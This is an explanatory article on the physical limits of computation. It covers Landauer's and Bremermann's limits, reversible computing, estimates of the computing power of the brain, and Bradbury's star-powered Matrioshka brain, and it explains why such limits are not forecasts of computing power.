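# Physical limits of computation and their use as forecasts of computing power

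## What a physical limit says, and how it differs from a forecast

The physical limits of computation are bounds that the laws of physics place on how fast any machine can compute, how much information it can hold and how much energy it must use. In 1961, the IBM physicist Rolf Landauer derived one of the best known, the minimum heat a computer must release for every bit of information it erases. Physicists and futurists have since calculated the most that a gram of matter, a planet or a star could compute, or what it could compute with technology that nobody has built. In 2000, the physicist Seth Lloyd calculated that a one-kilogram "ultimate laptop" could perform at most about 5 × 10^50 operations per second.

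People later cite such figures in arguments about superintelligent machines and about how many people could live in the future. In these arguments, a calculation of what physics permits can be used as a prediction of what people will build. That isn't always a mistake, because some authors did mean to predict, and some arguments need only a tiny fraction of the quoted figure. But judging the later use requires knowing whether the figure was originally a limit or a forecast.

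### Four kinds of statement

Spacecraft speeds illustrate the difference between a physical limit and a forecast. The speed of light, about 300,000 kilometres per second, is a ceiling, or upper bound, because if relativity holds, no spacecraft will ever go faster, whoever builds it and whatever they spend. In the 1970s members of the British Interplanetary Society designed a fusion-powered probe called Daedalus, which they calculated would reach about 12% of the speed of light. The calculated performance of an unbuilt machine is a design estimate. NASA's Parker Solar Probe has passed the Sun at about 190 kilometres per second, so a spacecraft can reach at least that speed with present rockets and the Sun's gravity. A claim that at least this much is achievable with given means is a lower bound on potential. Someone who gives a 10% chance that a probe will pass 1% of the speed of light before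 2100 is making a forecast.

These claims need very different evidence. A ceiling needs well-tested physics and an argument that covers every possible machine, including those nobody has thought of. A design estimate needs an account of the parts and how they work together, and it fails if one part doesn't work or the designer forgot something such as cooling. A lower bound on potential needs either a working example or a design with enough slack to tolerate some parts performing worse than expected. One author can therefore use a design to make an estimate, and another can divide that estimate by ten a few times, as a margin for error, and use the result as a lower bound. A forecast also needs evidence about people, including who wants the technology, who will pay for it, and how fast it has moved so far. It must include a date or a probability, because otherwise nobody can show that it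 was wrong.

A physical limit by itself supports only claims that something is impossible. The speed of light is enough to dismiss an advertisement for a probe that travels twice as fast as light, but it gives no reason to expect a probe at half the speed of light, because every slower speed is equally compatible with the limit. If physicists discovered that the true limit was ten times higher, nobody would have grounds to expect faster probes in the next decade.

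### Powers of ten and units

The numbers here are so large that usually only the exponent matters. A factor of ten is one order of magnitude, so 10^21 is six orders of magnitude, or a million times, larger than 10^15. An error of a factor of two is harmless, but confusion about units matters because authors count quite different things as one "operation".

The smallest unit of computation is a bit operation, in which a logic gate (a circuit of a few transistors) sets or combines single bits. An instruction is one command to a processor, such as adding two numbers or fetching one from memory. A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one piece of arithmetic on two numbers stored in a form like scientific notation. The number of bit operations it takes depends on how many bits each number has. FLOP/s means floating-point operations per second. The futurist Ray Kurzweil uses a looser unit, "calculations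 per second". According to *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith 2020), a survey of brain estimates, in 1999 Kurzweil counted one calculation each time a connection between neurons operated, and in 2005 he counted a thousand for a more demanding estimate.

The number of operations a chip performs per second depends on what counts as an operation. The NVIDIA H100, an AI processor, has 80 billion transistors and runs at 1.83 billion clock cycles per second. It performs 1.5 × 10^20 operations per second if every transistor counts as one operation per cycle, but about 10^15 if only 16-bit floating-point operations count. From these figures, Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) calculate in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* that there are about 148,000 transistors per floating-point operation. Only about a tenth of a chip's transistors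 typically switch in a given cycle, so each floating-point operation involves roughly 15,000 switches.

Merkle (1989), in *Energy Limits to the Computational Power of the Human Brain*, estimated that the brain performs 10^13 to 10^16 operations per second, mostly events at synapses, the junctions between neurons. Merkle then imagined a desktop computer performing 10^25 gate operations per second, divided that figure by the brain's, and concluded that the computer would have the abilities of a billion to a trillion people. But a synapse event is closer to a piece of arithmetic than to the switching of a gate. If each piece of arithmetic takes 15,000 switches, the same computer matches 70,000 to 70 million people. (A leaner design would reduce the estimate by less. Ho and colleagues allow 30 to 3,000 switches for a 4-bit operation.) Merkle's claim is also a forecast without a date, because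 it relies on a computer that "we will surely be able" to build once nanotechnology matures.

### The Landauer limit

To erase a bit is to set it to 0 whether it held a 0 or a 1. Two possible pasts then lead to a single present. The microscopic laws of physics never merge two states in this way, so the difference has to survive somewhere outside the memory, normally in the random motion of nearby atoms, as heat. Bennett (2011), in *Notes on Landauer's Principle, Reversible Computation, and Maxwell's Demon*, treats the principle as a direct consequence of the second law of thermodynamics. The minimum heat is kT ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T the absolute temperature. At a room temperature of 300 kelvin:

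1.38 × 10^-23 × 300 × 0.693 ≈ 2.9 × 10^-21 joules per bit.

One joule is therefore enough for at most about 3.5 × 10^20 erasures. *Landauer-Limited Dissipation in Quantum-Flux-Parametron Logic* (2025) compares the limit with the Carnot cycle, the ideal process that sets the largest share of heat any engine can turn into work. The comparison is apt because Carnot's result did not predict how good the next generation of steam engines would be.

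Real devices face tighter limits than Landauer's. Experimenters have verified his figure with colloidal particles, ion traps and nanomagnets. But *Thermodynamic Constraints in Dynamic Random-Access Memory Cells* (2025) reports an experiment that counted single electrons while erasing bits in silicon memory. The cells failed to reach the limit even with practically unlimited time, because they cannot start from thermal equilibrium. The gap is wider for arithmetic. An ordinary 4-bit operation erases at least four bits, so Landauer's limit alone would allow about 9 × 10^19 such operations per joule. For CMOS, the standard silicon technology, Ho and colleagues estimate a ceiling of 4.7 × 10^15 per joule, roughly two hundred times better than the chips of 2023 but four orders of magnitude below the Landauer figure. The CMOS ceiling is lower because a bit that must survive thermal noise needs ten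 to a hundred times the minimum energy, each operation switches many transistors, and the wires between them need charging too.

An author has to add a trend to turn this ceiling into a forecast. Greg Laughlin, Fred Adams and colleagues did so in a working paper described in Centauri Dreams' *A Black Cloud of Computation* (2021). They combined Landauer's limit with the growth of computing and the total power the Earth receives, and found that computing would need more power than that in about a century. They also name ways to avoid this, including reversible computing and an end to exponential economic growth. So their result is again a claim of impossibility, that present growth can't continue indefinitely on Earth with present kinds of computer, and it leaves open which of these changes will happen.

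The date in such an argument is only as reliable as the trend it assumes. According to *Energy-Efficient Algorithms* (2016), the energy efficiency of processors had doubled every 1.57 years since 1946 and would reach Landauer's limit within 15 to 60 years. The early end of that range assumes a gap of three orders of magnitude, or ten doublings. But Ho and colleagues put the doubling time since 2000 at 2.7 years. At that rate, ten doublings take 27 years instead of 16, which moves the forecast back by about a decade even though the limit is the same.

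### Computing without erasing

Landauer's limit applies to erasing information, and a computer can work without doing that. An AND gate loses information because it outputs 0 for three of its four possible inputs, so a 0 doesn't reveal which input produced it. A Toffoli gate takes three bits and flips the third only if the other two are both 1, so applying it twice restores the original bits. *Kinetic Inductors Enable Reversible Logic* (2026) notes that physics sets no known minimum on the heat from reversible gates like this one. Bennett (1973), in *Logical Reversibility of Computation*, showed that a general-purpose computer can work reversibly at every step. It saves every intermediate result, copies the answer onto blank memory, and then runs the computation backward, which undoes the saved results instead of erasing them.

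The hardware must also waste little energy when it switches. A conventional gate wastes ½CV² when it charges a capacitance C to a voltage V. If the voltage instead rises gradually over a time t through a resistance R, and t is much longer than RC, the waste falls to a fraction 2RC/t of that amount, so making t ten times longer cuts the waste by a factor of ten. *Evaluating Positive Feedback Adiabatic Logic in 16nm FinFET with a Realistic Power-Clock* (2026) gives this standard formula. About a dozen research programmes have made test chips on this principle, but the chips are a long way from the Landauer scale. *Classical Reversible Computation by Quantum Coherence* (Loss, 2026) proposes using electron spins instead. It estimates from the design that the gate energy would be about a hundred times kT ln 2 at 4 kelvin, and that an improved version could fall below kT ln 2.

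Reversible computing still uses some energy when memory and time are limited. Thumann and Soloveichik (2026), in *Energy-optimal scheduling for clocked reversible computing*, analyse a long computation on a machine that can hold a fixed number of saved states. With room for eight, a machine that erases nothing and reversibly clears its intermediate states can complete at most 128 stages. Room for a ninth doubles this limit but nearly triples the number of steps, and each step uses some energy when performed in finite time. They prove that, for long computations, a schedule that alternates a block of reversible work with a single erasure minimises energy use. If one erasure uses less energy than one reversible step, the machine minimises energy use by erasing at every opportunity.

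Correcting errors takes energy even in a reversible computer. When noise flips a bit, the machine must identify which bit flipped, and this leaves a record that it must clear to make room for the next one. Running the computation backward won't clear the record, because the error did not follow from the input. The machine has to erase it, which dissipates at least the energy set by Landauer's limit. If noise causes an error in one step out of a million, the records contain about 2 × 10^-5 bits per step on average, and the minimum energy to erase them is about fifty thousand times less than for erasing one bit per step. This minimum grows with the error rate. Bennett observed that most discussions of the subject ignore hardware errors and that the thermodynamics of correcting them seemed to be in its infancy.

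Dividing a star's power output by kT ln 2 gives the maximum rate of bit erasure at temperature T. This does not limit the rate of computation, because a reversible machine could do more with the same energy.

### How much computation matches a human brain

Many later arguments divide the power of an imagined computer by the power of a brain to get a number of minds. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (Shiller, 2026) uses the same step in nearer-term work, converting projected chip capacity into a number of AI individuals. The result depends directly on the divisor, and published divisors mostly lie between 10^13 and 10^19 operations per second.

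Carlsmith's report, written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, groups the ways of estimating how much computing power would match the human brain. The most common is to count parts. A brain has perhaps 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, each receiving a signal 0.1 to 1 times per second. At 1 to 100 FLOP per signal, the total is 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s. Merkle's version used 10^15 synapses and ten signals per second, for a total of 10^16. A second way is to estimate the computation needed to reproduce what one part of the brain does and scale up, as the roboticist Hans Moravec did in 1988 with the retina. A third is to estimate the computation needed to simulate the biology, as the researchers Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom did in 2008 for different levels of detail.

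| Author | Method | Per second | Unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1988 | Retina, scaled up | 10^14 | calculations |
| Merkle, 1989 | Synapses, energy use and retina | 10^13–10^16 | mixed |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | Brain regions, scaled up | 10^14–10^15 | calculations |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | Synapse signals, a thousand calculations each | 10^19 | calculations |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008 | Simulation of spiking neurons | 10^18 | FLOP |
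| Carlsmith, 2020 | Synapses, neurons and learning | 10^13–10^17 | FLOP |

Newer work hasn't narrowed the range. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) adopts 10^16 FLOP/s as a convention and says the question has no canonical answer. *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* (2025) estimates 8.6 × 10^16 to 1.7 × 10^18 and, by a different method, 6.2 × 10^18. The first range assumes that every neuron fires at its maximum rate, a thousand times per second or more, so it is closer to an upper limit on what that model of the brain could do than to an estimate of what a brain does. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, starts from Carlsmith's 10^15 and raises it by one to two orders of magnitude, on the grounds that brains are unusually efficient.

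Landauer's limit can help bound the brain's computing power from above. A brain runs on about 20 watts at 310 kelvin, which is enough for at most 7 × 10^21 bit erasures per second. If the brain did arithmetic the way digital multipliers do, at 512 erasures per 8-bit multiplication, it could do about 10^19 multiplications per second. But it may not work like that, and in principle some of its processes could be reversible. Carlsmith thinks reversible processes are unlikely, partly because a single nerve impulse in the cortex dissipates 10^10 to 10^11 times kT. He gives less than a 10% chance that matching the brain takes more than 10^21 FLOP/s.

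Carlsmith judges that 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to perform the tasks a brain can perform, given the right software. Better software might need far less. If 10^15 does suffice, a computer with 10^25 FLOP/s could match at least ten billion brains on these tasks. Carlsmith's definition leaves out consciousness and moral status. A brain emulation, which simulates a particular brain closely enough to behave as that brain does, may need much more computation. In an informal poll at a workshop on the subject, participants placed the necessary level of detail somewhere between 10^18 and 10^25 FLOP/s.

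## Bremermann's limit, 1962: an argument that speed would not be enough

Landauer's limit concerns heat, and a computer that erases nothing can avoid it. A year after Landauer's paper, Hans Bremermann, a mathematician at the University of California, Berkeley, proposed a limit on speed that would apply even to a computer that wasted no energy. In *Optimization Through Evolution and Recombination* (1962), he conjectured that no system, artificial or living, can process more than 2 × 10^47 bits per second per gram of its mass, including the power supply. Processing a bit here means sending it over a channel inside the machine, for example from the memory to the arithmetic unit, and Bremermann added up the traffic on all the channels. The limit therefore applies to the number of bits moved, not to the number of gate or arithmetic operations.

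Bremermann wanted the figure in order to argue that certain problems would stay out of reach however fast computers became.

### From mass to bits per second

A machine has to represent information physically, and Bremermann used John von Neumann's word "marker" for whatever does this, such as a hole in a paper tape or a magnetised strip. Suppose the markers are energy levels, and the machine can tell two levels apart only if they differ by at least ΔE. A total energy E then provides n = E/ΔE steps to divide among the markers. One marker that uses all n steps has n + 1 possible levels, so it holds log₂(n + 1) bits, whereas n markers with one step each hold n bits. With eight steps, for example, one marker holds about 3.2 bits and eight markers hold eight. The machine therefore stores the most information by using as many two-level markers as possible, which gives E/ΔE bits.

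The most energy that a machine of mass m can use is mc², where c is the speed of light. For the smallest usable step, Bremermann turned to Heisenberg's uncertainty principle in the form ΔE Δt ≥ h, where h is Planck's constant, and took Δt to be the time spent on the measurement. A machine that reads its markers faster then needs bigger steps and has fewer of them. In a time Δt it can read at most mc²Δt/h bits, so its rate is at most mc²/h. For one gram:

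(9.0 × 10^13 joules) ÷ (6.63 × 10^-34 joule-seconds) ≈ 1.36 × 10^47 bits per second.

Bremermann rounded up c² and then the result, to 2 × 10^47. He called this a generous estimate because part of the mass has to serve as measuring apparatus, and because the readings would sometimes be wrong and the machine would have to repeat some work. The estimate is also generous because the formula counts the computer's whole mass as energy, and one gram converted to energy matches about 21,000 tonnes of TNT.

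Bremermann also called the result a conjecture and said the argument did not cover all the ramifications. Some people who saw it before publication wanted sharper estimates for particular kinds of machine. He replied that the bound was valuable because it was universal, applying to serial and parallel computers however they were built. He treated heat separately. Citing Landauer's 1961 paper, he advised anyone who wanted to save energy to run a computer cold and use many slow channels, a design far from that of the fastest possible machine.

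### Problems too large to search

Bremermann next imagined a computer as heavy as the Earth that had been running for as long as the Earth has existed. He used a mass of 6 × 10^27 grams and an age of up to 10^10 years, or about 3 × 10^17 seconds:

2 × 10^47 × 6 × 10^27 × 3 × 10^17 ≈ 4 × 10^92 bits,

or at most about 10^93. Marvin Minsky, an early AI researcher, had put the number of possible move sequences in chess at about 10^120. Even at one bit per sequence, the Earth-sized computer would need 10^27 times the age of the Earth to go through them. A mosaic of 100 × 100 black or white cells has about 10^3000 possible patterns, and Bremermann pointed out that this is a coarse picture by the standards of television.

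Bremermann concluded that for problems in principle, "present day computers are about as fast as they ever will be". The arithmetic supports this for exhaustive search. Suppose a computer of 1962 handled a billion bits per second and used one bit for each pattern. In 10^10 years it could go through every pattern of a 9 × 9 mosaic, but not of a 10 × 10 one. The Earth-sized computer is 66 orders of magnitude faster, yet in the same time it could only manage 17 × 17. Each extra cell doubles the number of patterns, so a millionfold increase in speed adds only 20 cells.

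This is a sound use of an upper limit, because if the fastest possible machine can't finish a search, no slower machine can. The conclusion also holds despite large errors in the physics, because if the true limit were a million times higher, the largest searchable problem would again grow by only 20 cells.

The rest of the paper is about what to do instead. Bremermann counted about 10,000 human genes and supposed that each had two forms, which again gives 10^3000 combinations, far too many for natural selection to have tried. Selection can improve one gene at a time, but it gets stuck when progress requires two changes at once. In his example, fitness is ½ with both genes off, 0 with only one on, and 1 with both on. Bremermann suspected that sexual reproduction helps populations escape such traps, and he tested the idea with a programmer, S. Salaff, by "mating" partial solutions to mathematical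 problems on a computer. The results on systems of linear equations were not spectacular. On linear programming, which minimizes a quantity within a set of constraints, the method came close to the answer in seconds with four variables but stalled with eight.

### Better methods

Later writers called any problem that requires processing more than 10^93 bits "transcomputational". Lipton and Regan (2015), in *Transcomputational Problems*, follow the common practice of attributing the term to Bremermann, though it does not occur in the 1962 paper. They object that a better algorithm can easily get around the limit. Nobody can test whether a large number is prime by trying every possible divisor, but other methods settle the question quickly. They also retell a story from Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, whose first program was meant to move a knight over every square of a chessboard exactly once.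 Before running it, Wozniak worked out that trying all the moves would take about 10^25 years. A rule published in 1823, to always move to the square with the fewest onward moves, usually finds a route without searching. Where no such shortcut exists, people can often accept an approximate answer or solve only the cases that matter to them.

Bremermann would have agreed, since he ended by calling for refinements, tricks and a theory of heuristics. The objection is stronger against the idea of a transcomputational problem. If a problem has 2^309 combinations, trying them all needs more than 10^93 bits. Showing that the problem can't be solved with fewer requires a proof that no better method exists, and such proofs are rare. Lipton and Regan mention one by Larry Stockmeyer, who proved that any circuit able to decide a certain class of logical formulas of up to 640 characters must have more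 gates than the observable universe has atoms. Even this proof does not rule out a small program that handles every formula anyone will ever write down.

Bremermann's remark about the computers of his day would have failed as a forecast about machines in general. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion by examining about 200 million positions per second, or roughly 10^12 in a game. That is a negligible share of 10^120, so the program owed its success to good methods for choosing and judging positions. But no computer of 1962 could have examined 10^12 positions in a game. Bremermann's argument rules out only exhaustive search, and he said that faster computers would be a great help.

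### The misread uncertainty relation

The weakest step in Bremermann's derivation is his use of Heisenberg's uncertainty principle. He took it to mean that measuring an energy to within ΔE requires a time of at least h/ΔE. Yakir Aharonov and David Bohm had argued against this reading in 1961, and Lloyd (2000), in *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, calls it a fallacy that they put to rest. The principle actually sets a minimum time for a quantum system with an energy spread of ΔE to change into a fully distinguishable state. It does not limit how fast somebody can measure the system's energy.

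In later papers Bremermann used Claude Shannon's formula for the capacity of a noisy channel and equated the noise with the quantum uncertainty in energy. Bekenstein and Schiffer (1990), in *Quantum Limitations on the Storage and Transmission of Information*, report that critics objected to deriving a quantum result from a classical formula and found the link between noise and uncertainty unclear. *Quantum speed limits* (2017), a review, calls the argument almost heuristic.

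Another gap in Bremermann's argument is that his derivation covers only machines that store bits as energy levels. To extend it to all others, he wrote only that any measurement seems to be equivalent to a measurement of energy. Landauer (1994), in *Zig-Zag Path to Understanding*, describes the same kind of mistake elsewhere in the subject, though without mentioning Bremermann. For years physicists calculated the energy used to measure a molecule by bouncing light off it, and assumed that every other method must use as much. Landauer concluded that quick estimates of the limits of computing had been wrong with remarkable consistency.

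Bremermann's number has held up better than his argument for it. Bekenstein and Schiffer derived limits on communication in several other ways, and Lloyd replaced the measurement argument with the Margolus–Levitin theorem, which limits how fast a system with a given average energy can change state. The table applies each result to the full mass-energy of one gram.

| Argument | Ceiling per second | Multiple of mc²/h |
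|---|---|---|
| Bremermann, 1962, before rounding | 1.4 × 10^47 bits | 1 |
| Bremermann, later version with Shannon's formula | 5.1 × 10^47 bits | 3.8 |
| Bekenstein and Schiffer, one channel, fixed maximum energy | 1.4 × 10^47 bits | 1 |
| Bekenstein and Schiffer, one channel, fixed average energy | 1.9 × 10^47 bits | 1.4 |
| Bekenstein and Schiffer, from a limit on stored information | 7.7 × 10^48 bits | 57 |
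| Lloyd, 2000 | 5.4 × 10^47 operations | 4 |

The third row comes from counting the distinct signals that a given amount of energy allows, and it matches the 1962 formula exactly. Bekenstein and Schiffer therefore describe Bremermann's work as vindicated to some extent. *Quantum speed limits and the maximal rate of information production* (2019) derives bounds of the same type from two established results in quantum theory instead of the original plausibility arguments.

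Bekenstein and Schiffer found that the ceiling rises with the logarithm of the number of channels sharing the energy, whereas Bremermann thought that dividing it made no difference. The effect is small, since their formula gives about 77 times mc²/h for 10^23 identical channels. A more basic qualification is that most of these results concern sending signals, and they limit computing only if one accepts Bremermann's definition of processing as sending bits between parts of a machine. Jordan (2017), in *Fast quantum computation at arbitrarily low energy*, described quantum systems for which energy alone sets no limit on computing speed, so a true ceiling needs further physical assumptions. The figure of about 10^47 is best treated as a ceiling given those assumptions, uncertain by perhaps two orders of magnitude. Known devices come nowhere near it, and *Black holes and information theory*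 calls it "rather lax".

### One step at a time

The bound applies to a machine's total traffic, so it doesn't say how quickly a computer can take one step after another. W. W. Bledsoe, to whom Bremermann had described the conjecture in 1960, used it to find a minimum time for fetching a bit from memory. If a computer must be able to fetch any bit within a time T, it can't be much wider than the distance light travels in T, so a faster memory has to be smaller. Bremermann's bound, called b here, also limits each gram to bT stored bits, because the gram could not deliver more than that in the time. For material of density d, the total number of stored bits is then at most

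4 d b c³ T⁴.

For the smallest conceivable computer, which holds two bits, Bledsoe assumed a density of no more than 20 grams per cubic centimetre and found that T must be at least about 10^-20 seconds. Osmium is slightly denser, but the fourth power makes the difference trivial. The formula implies that a two-bit computer at this limit would weigh about as much as an electron, so the result is useless for design. It does limit a serial machine to about 10^20 steps per second, but a parallel machine can take many steps at once.

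Gorelik (2009), in *Bremermann's Limit and cGh-physics*, dropped the assumption about density and added gravity. A heavier processor has more energy and could in principle work faster, but it must also be larger to avoid collapsing into a black hole, so signals take longer to cross it. Together, these conditions limit a serial processor of any mass to about 10^43 bits per second. This limit replaces Bremermann's for serial processors. For a computer as heavy as the Earth, Bremermann's figure would imply steps of 10^-75 seconds, far shorter than any time to which present physics applies.

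### How the conjecture hardened

Later statements of the limit often lack Bremermann's caution. Gorelik credits the cybernetician W. Ross Ashby with first stressing its importance. *Bremermann's limit*, an index page to Ashby's journal, summarises a 1965 entry as saying that selecting one item from more than 10^(10^47) is physically impossible. The summary gives no mass or duration, yet such a selection takes about 3 × 10^47 bits, which two grams of matter could process in a second at Bremermann's rate. Krippendorff, in *Bremermann's Limit*, a dictionary entry on cybernetics, states the conjecture as fact and adds that computers fall short because their designers do "not yet" use atomic events. The words "not yet" hint at a forecast that the derivation does not support. *The Search for Technosignatures* (2026), a review of ways to detect alien technology, describes the bound as a fundamental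 limit on bit flips, which also changes the unit.

### Choosing the length of a key

Cryptographers can use the limit without forecasting computing power. A cipher's key is a string of bits, and an attacker with no better method can try every possible key. Each added bit doubles the work. To be sure that a key is long enough to defeat this attack by any computer, the defender needs an upper limit on how much computation is possible.

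An Earth-sized computer at Bremermann's limit processes 1.2 × 10^75 bits per second. If testing a key took only one bit of processing, far less than any real test takes, the computer would find a 128-bit key almost instantly and try every 256-bit key in about a minute and a half. Trying every 512-bit key would take more than 10^71 years. The doubts about Bremermann's physics hardly matter here, because a designer who thinks the bound may be a hundred times too low can compensate by adding seven bits to the key.

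Keys of 256 bits are already long enough to resist conventional computers, which face a much lower speed limit. If a computer erases at least one bit per key at room temperature, Landauer's limit allows it to test about 1.3 × 10^47 keys per second using the Sun's entire power output. Trying every 256-bit key would then take about 3 × 10^22 years.

None of this protects against an attacker who steals the key or finds a weakness in the cipher. A quantum computer would also need fewer steps, because Lov Grover's 1996 algorithm searches N possibilities in about √N steps. It would find a 512-bit key in about 2^256 steps, as many as a conventional computer needs for a 256-bit key, so doubling the key length restores the original margin.

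## Computers the size of planets and stars: Bradbury and Sandberg, 1997 to 1999

Bremermann imagined a computer as heavy as the Earth to show what no machine could do, so he did not need to explain how to build, power or cool it. In the 1990s, members of the Extropians mailing list, a forum for futurists, discussed those questions. They called a computer the size of a planet a "Jupiter brain". Anders Sandberg, a Swedish computational neuroscientist who took part, told the magazine Vice in *We should look for star sized supercomputers to find aliens* that the name began as something of a joke by Keith Henson and others.

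Later writers often cite two studies together, although they had different aims. The futurist Robert Bradbury designed a computer that would use the whole energy output of a star, and expected technological progress to lead to it. Sandberg asked what limits physics would place on a planet-sized computer, and worked out designs as examples.

### Nested shells around a star

In 1960 the physicist Freeman Dyson suggested that an advanced civilization might surround its star with structures that collect all of its light. Such a "Dyson sphere" would have to be a swarm of separate satellites, because a rigid shell would be unstable. Dyson wanted to show that building one was physically possible. Wright (2023), in *Application of the Thermodynamics of Radiation to Dyson Spheres as Work Extractors*, quotes him as saying that "crude and clumsy methods" would be adequate and that he saw no need to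 discuss who would want to do it. Dyson was therefore claiming a lower bound on what such a civilization could do, since better methods could only improve on crude ones.

In *M-Brains trump J-Brains*, Bradbury (1999) proposed using a Dyson sphere as a computer, which he called a Matrioshka brain after the Russian nesting dolls. He considered Jupiter brains, computers the size of Jupiter, obsolete because they can't use all of a star's power without melting. An object that size would have to glow at about 18,000 kelvin to radiate the Sun's whole output, three times as hot as the Sun's surface, because it has only about a hundredth of the Sun's surface area. Bradbury added that a solid planet-sized computer would waste most of its energy pumping coolant through its interior.

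Bradbury's design spreads the computer over several shells. The innermost shell absorbs starlight, computes with the energy and gives off the same amount of energy as heat, because computing degrades energy without using it up. The heat flows outward to a larger, cooler shell, which runs on it and passes it on. The last shell radiates into space at or slightly above 2.7 kelvin, the temperature of the cosmic background radiation.

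The outer shells must be enormous because cool surfaces radiate little power per square metre. Halving the absolute temperature cuts that power by a factor of 16. To radiate the Sun's output, a shell at 1,000 kelvin needs a radius of about 0.16 astronomical units (the distance from the Earth to the Sun is one unit). A shell at 100 kelvin needs about 16 units, and one at 10 kelvin about 1,600. In *Reversible computing & MBrains* (1999), Bradbury explained that each shell would use materials suited to its temperature, with candidates ranging from titanium carbide and diamond to high-temperature superconductors.

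Bradbury set out the idea at length in "Matrioshka Brains", a paper he began in 1997. The machine would run on about 10^26 watts, the output of a star. It would be built from all the useful material in a solar system, which he estimated at about 10^26 kilograms, or 17 times the mass of the Earth. He told a reader in *Re: Matrioshka Brain detail* (1999) that the paper was "more a collection of notes" than a formal presentation.

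Bradbury also predicted that continued economic growth and progress in chip speed, neuroscience and programming would lead to Matrioshka brains. He gave no date or probability for this prediction, and it depends on those trends continuing for a very long way. By Wright's rough estimate, humanity had put about 0.1 square kilometres of solar panels into orbit by 2023, enough to block 10^-19 of the Sun's light.

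### Where 10^42 comes from

Later writers took the figure of 10^42 operations per second from Bradbury, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom used it in counting possible future lives. That rate matches what the Sun could power if every computer were as efficient as one that the engineer Eric Drexler designed in his 1992 book *Nanosystems*.

Drexler's computer is mechanical. Rods about a nanometre wide slide inside a diamond-like solid, and a knob on one rod either blocks another rod or lets it pass, which does the job of a transistor. A processor with a million of these locks would fit into a cube 400 nanometres wide. Drexler calculated that it would execute about a billion instructions per second on 60 billionths of a watt:

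10^9 ÷ (6 × 10^-8) ≈ 1.7 × 10^16 instructions per joule.

Rounding this to 10^16, and the Sun's output of 3.8 × 10^26 watts to 10^26, gives

10^26 joules per second × 10^16 operations per joule = 10^42 operations per second.

The unrounded values give about 6 × 10^42. Bradbury's figure is a design estimate, because nobody has built a processor of this kind. If real rods wasted a thousand times more energy than Drexler calculated, the total would fall to 10^39.

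Cooling limits how tightly the processors can be packed. A cubic centimetre filled with them would produce almost a million watts, and Bradbury quoted Drexler's remark that this density of heat "exceeds any possible means of cooling". Drexler thought that a coolant could carry off about 100,000 watts, so about a tenth of the cube could hold working processors, which together would execute 10^21 instructions per second.

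The Sun could power about 10^21 such cubes. Stacked together, they would form a block 100 kilometres on each side and weigh less than a ten-millionth of Bradbury's 10^26 kilograms. The supply of energy, not of matter for processors, therefore limits the total. Bradbury expected the radiators and coolant to weigh far more than the computers, and said he had yet to work out this part of the design.

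A mailing-list post of May 1999, *RE: Jupiter brain substrate*, also started from Drexler's work but multiplied by volume and left out the power supply. It assumed 10^20 instructions per second in each cubic centimetre and a sphere 100,000 kilometres across, with a tenth of its mass used for computers. The result was about 10^49 instructions per second, ten million times Bradbury's figure for a whole star. At Drexler's 10^16 instructions per joule, this Jupiter brain would need the power of more than a million Suns, and its surface would have to be at hundreds of thousands of degrees to radiate the heat.

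Bradbury's total may not depend on mechanical computers. Ho and colleagues estimate that standard silicon chips can perform at most 4.7 × 10^15 four-bit operations per joule. At that efficiency, chips using the Sun's whole output would perform 1.8 × 10^42 operations per second, though a four-bit operation does less work than one of Drexler's instructions.

In the July 1999 post, Bradbury also put the machine's "thought capacity" at 10^15 to 10^16 times that of the entire human population. If he was already assuming 10^42 operations per second and six billion people, he was allowing between 2 × 10^16 and 2 × 10^17 operations per second for each brain. That is in the upper half of the published range, and a lower estimate for the brain would have given him a larger ratio.

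### What the shells add

The calculation of 10^42 does not use the nested shells. Bradbury thought that a single shell might use about 30% of a star's energy and a nest of them 80 to 90%. Even if he was right, nesting would improve the result only about threefold, which hardly matters in a figure rounded to the nearest power of ten. Wright calculated that a single shell at 300 kelvin with ideal equipment could turn 95% of the energy in sunlight into useful work.

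For computers running at Landauer's limit, Wright proved that inner shells add nothing. Each erased bit adds a fixed amount of entropy (a measure of disorder) to the heat that leaves the machine. A shell can therefore erase bits only as fast as it sends out more entropy than it takes in. The same power carries more entropy at a lower temperature, in proportion to 1/T. Call the star's temperature T*, the inner shell's T₁ and the outer shell's T₂. The number of bits that each shell can erase per second is then proportional to:

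- inner shell: 1/T₁ − 1/T*
- outer shell: 1/T₂ − 1/T₁

The sum is 1/T₂ − 1/T*, which the outer shell could achieve alone. With less-than-ideal engines, the inner shells are a disadvantage, because each conversion loses something. At the Landauer limit, Wright's result contradicts Bradbury's claim that his nested shells are an optimal architecture for computing.

Nesting does help computers that work far above the limit and use the same energy per operation at any temperature, because each shell can reuse the energy flowing out from the one inside it. Wright calculated that five shells, at 1,000, 300, 100, 30 and 10 kelvin, could do work equal to 3.6 times the star's output. An infinite number of shells between the same temperatures would reach only 5.4 times the output. If Drexler's computers could work across this range, the five shells would raise Bradbury's 10^42 to about 4 × 10^42.

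Another member of the mailing list, Wei Dai, suggested replacing the shells with a single very cold spherical computer at the centre of a civilization. It would work reversibly and send its unwanted bits to the outskirts, or to black holes, for erasure. Bradbury found the use of black holes "very interesting" but rejected the single cold computer. He argued that computers packed into one place would use all their power to pump coolant, and that very cold ones would need radiators so large that communication would slow down.

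### Sandberg's limits

Sandberg's *The physics of information processing superobjects* (1999) reviewed the upper limits on what very large computers in general can do. The abstract, which the economist Robin Hanson posted in *New Article at Journal of Transhumanism* (1999), describes the aim as "sketching the constraints" that physics places on density, speed, size, energy dissipation and communication.

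*Matrioshka Brains*, a set of lecture notes based partly on Sandberg's paper, gives the main figures for storage density and switching speed. Ordinary diamond-like matter could store about 10^21 bits per cubic centimetre. Matter as dense as a white dwarf, the collapsed remnant of a star like the Sun, might store 10^30, and matter as dense as a neutron star 10^40. Molecular devices can't switch in less than about 10^-15 seconds, because the energies involved in faster switching would break chemical bonds. Devices made of nuclear matter might switch in 10^-24 seconds, but nobody knows how to build them.

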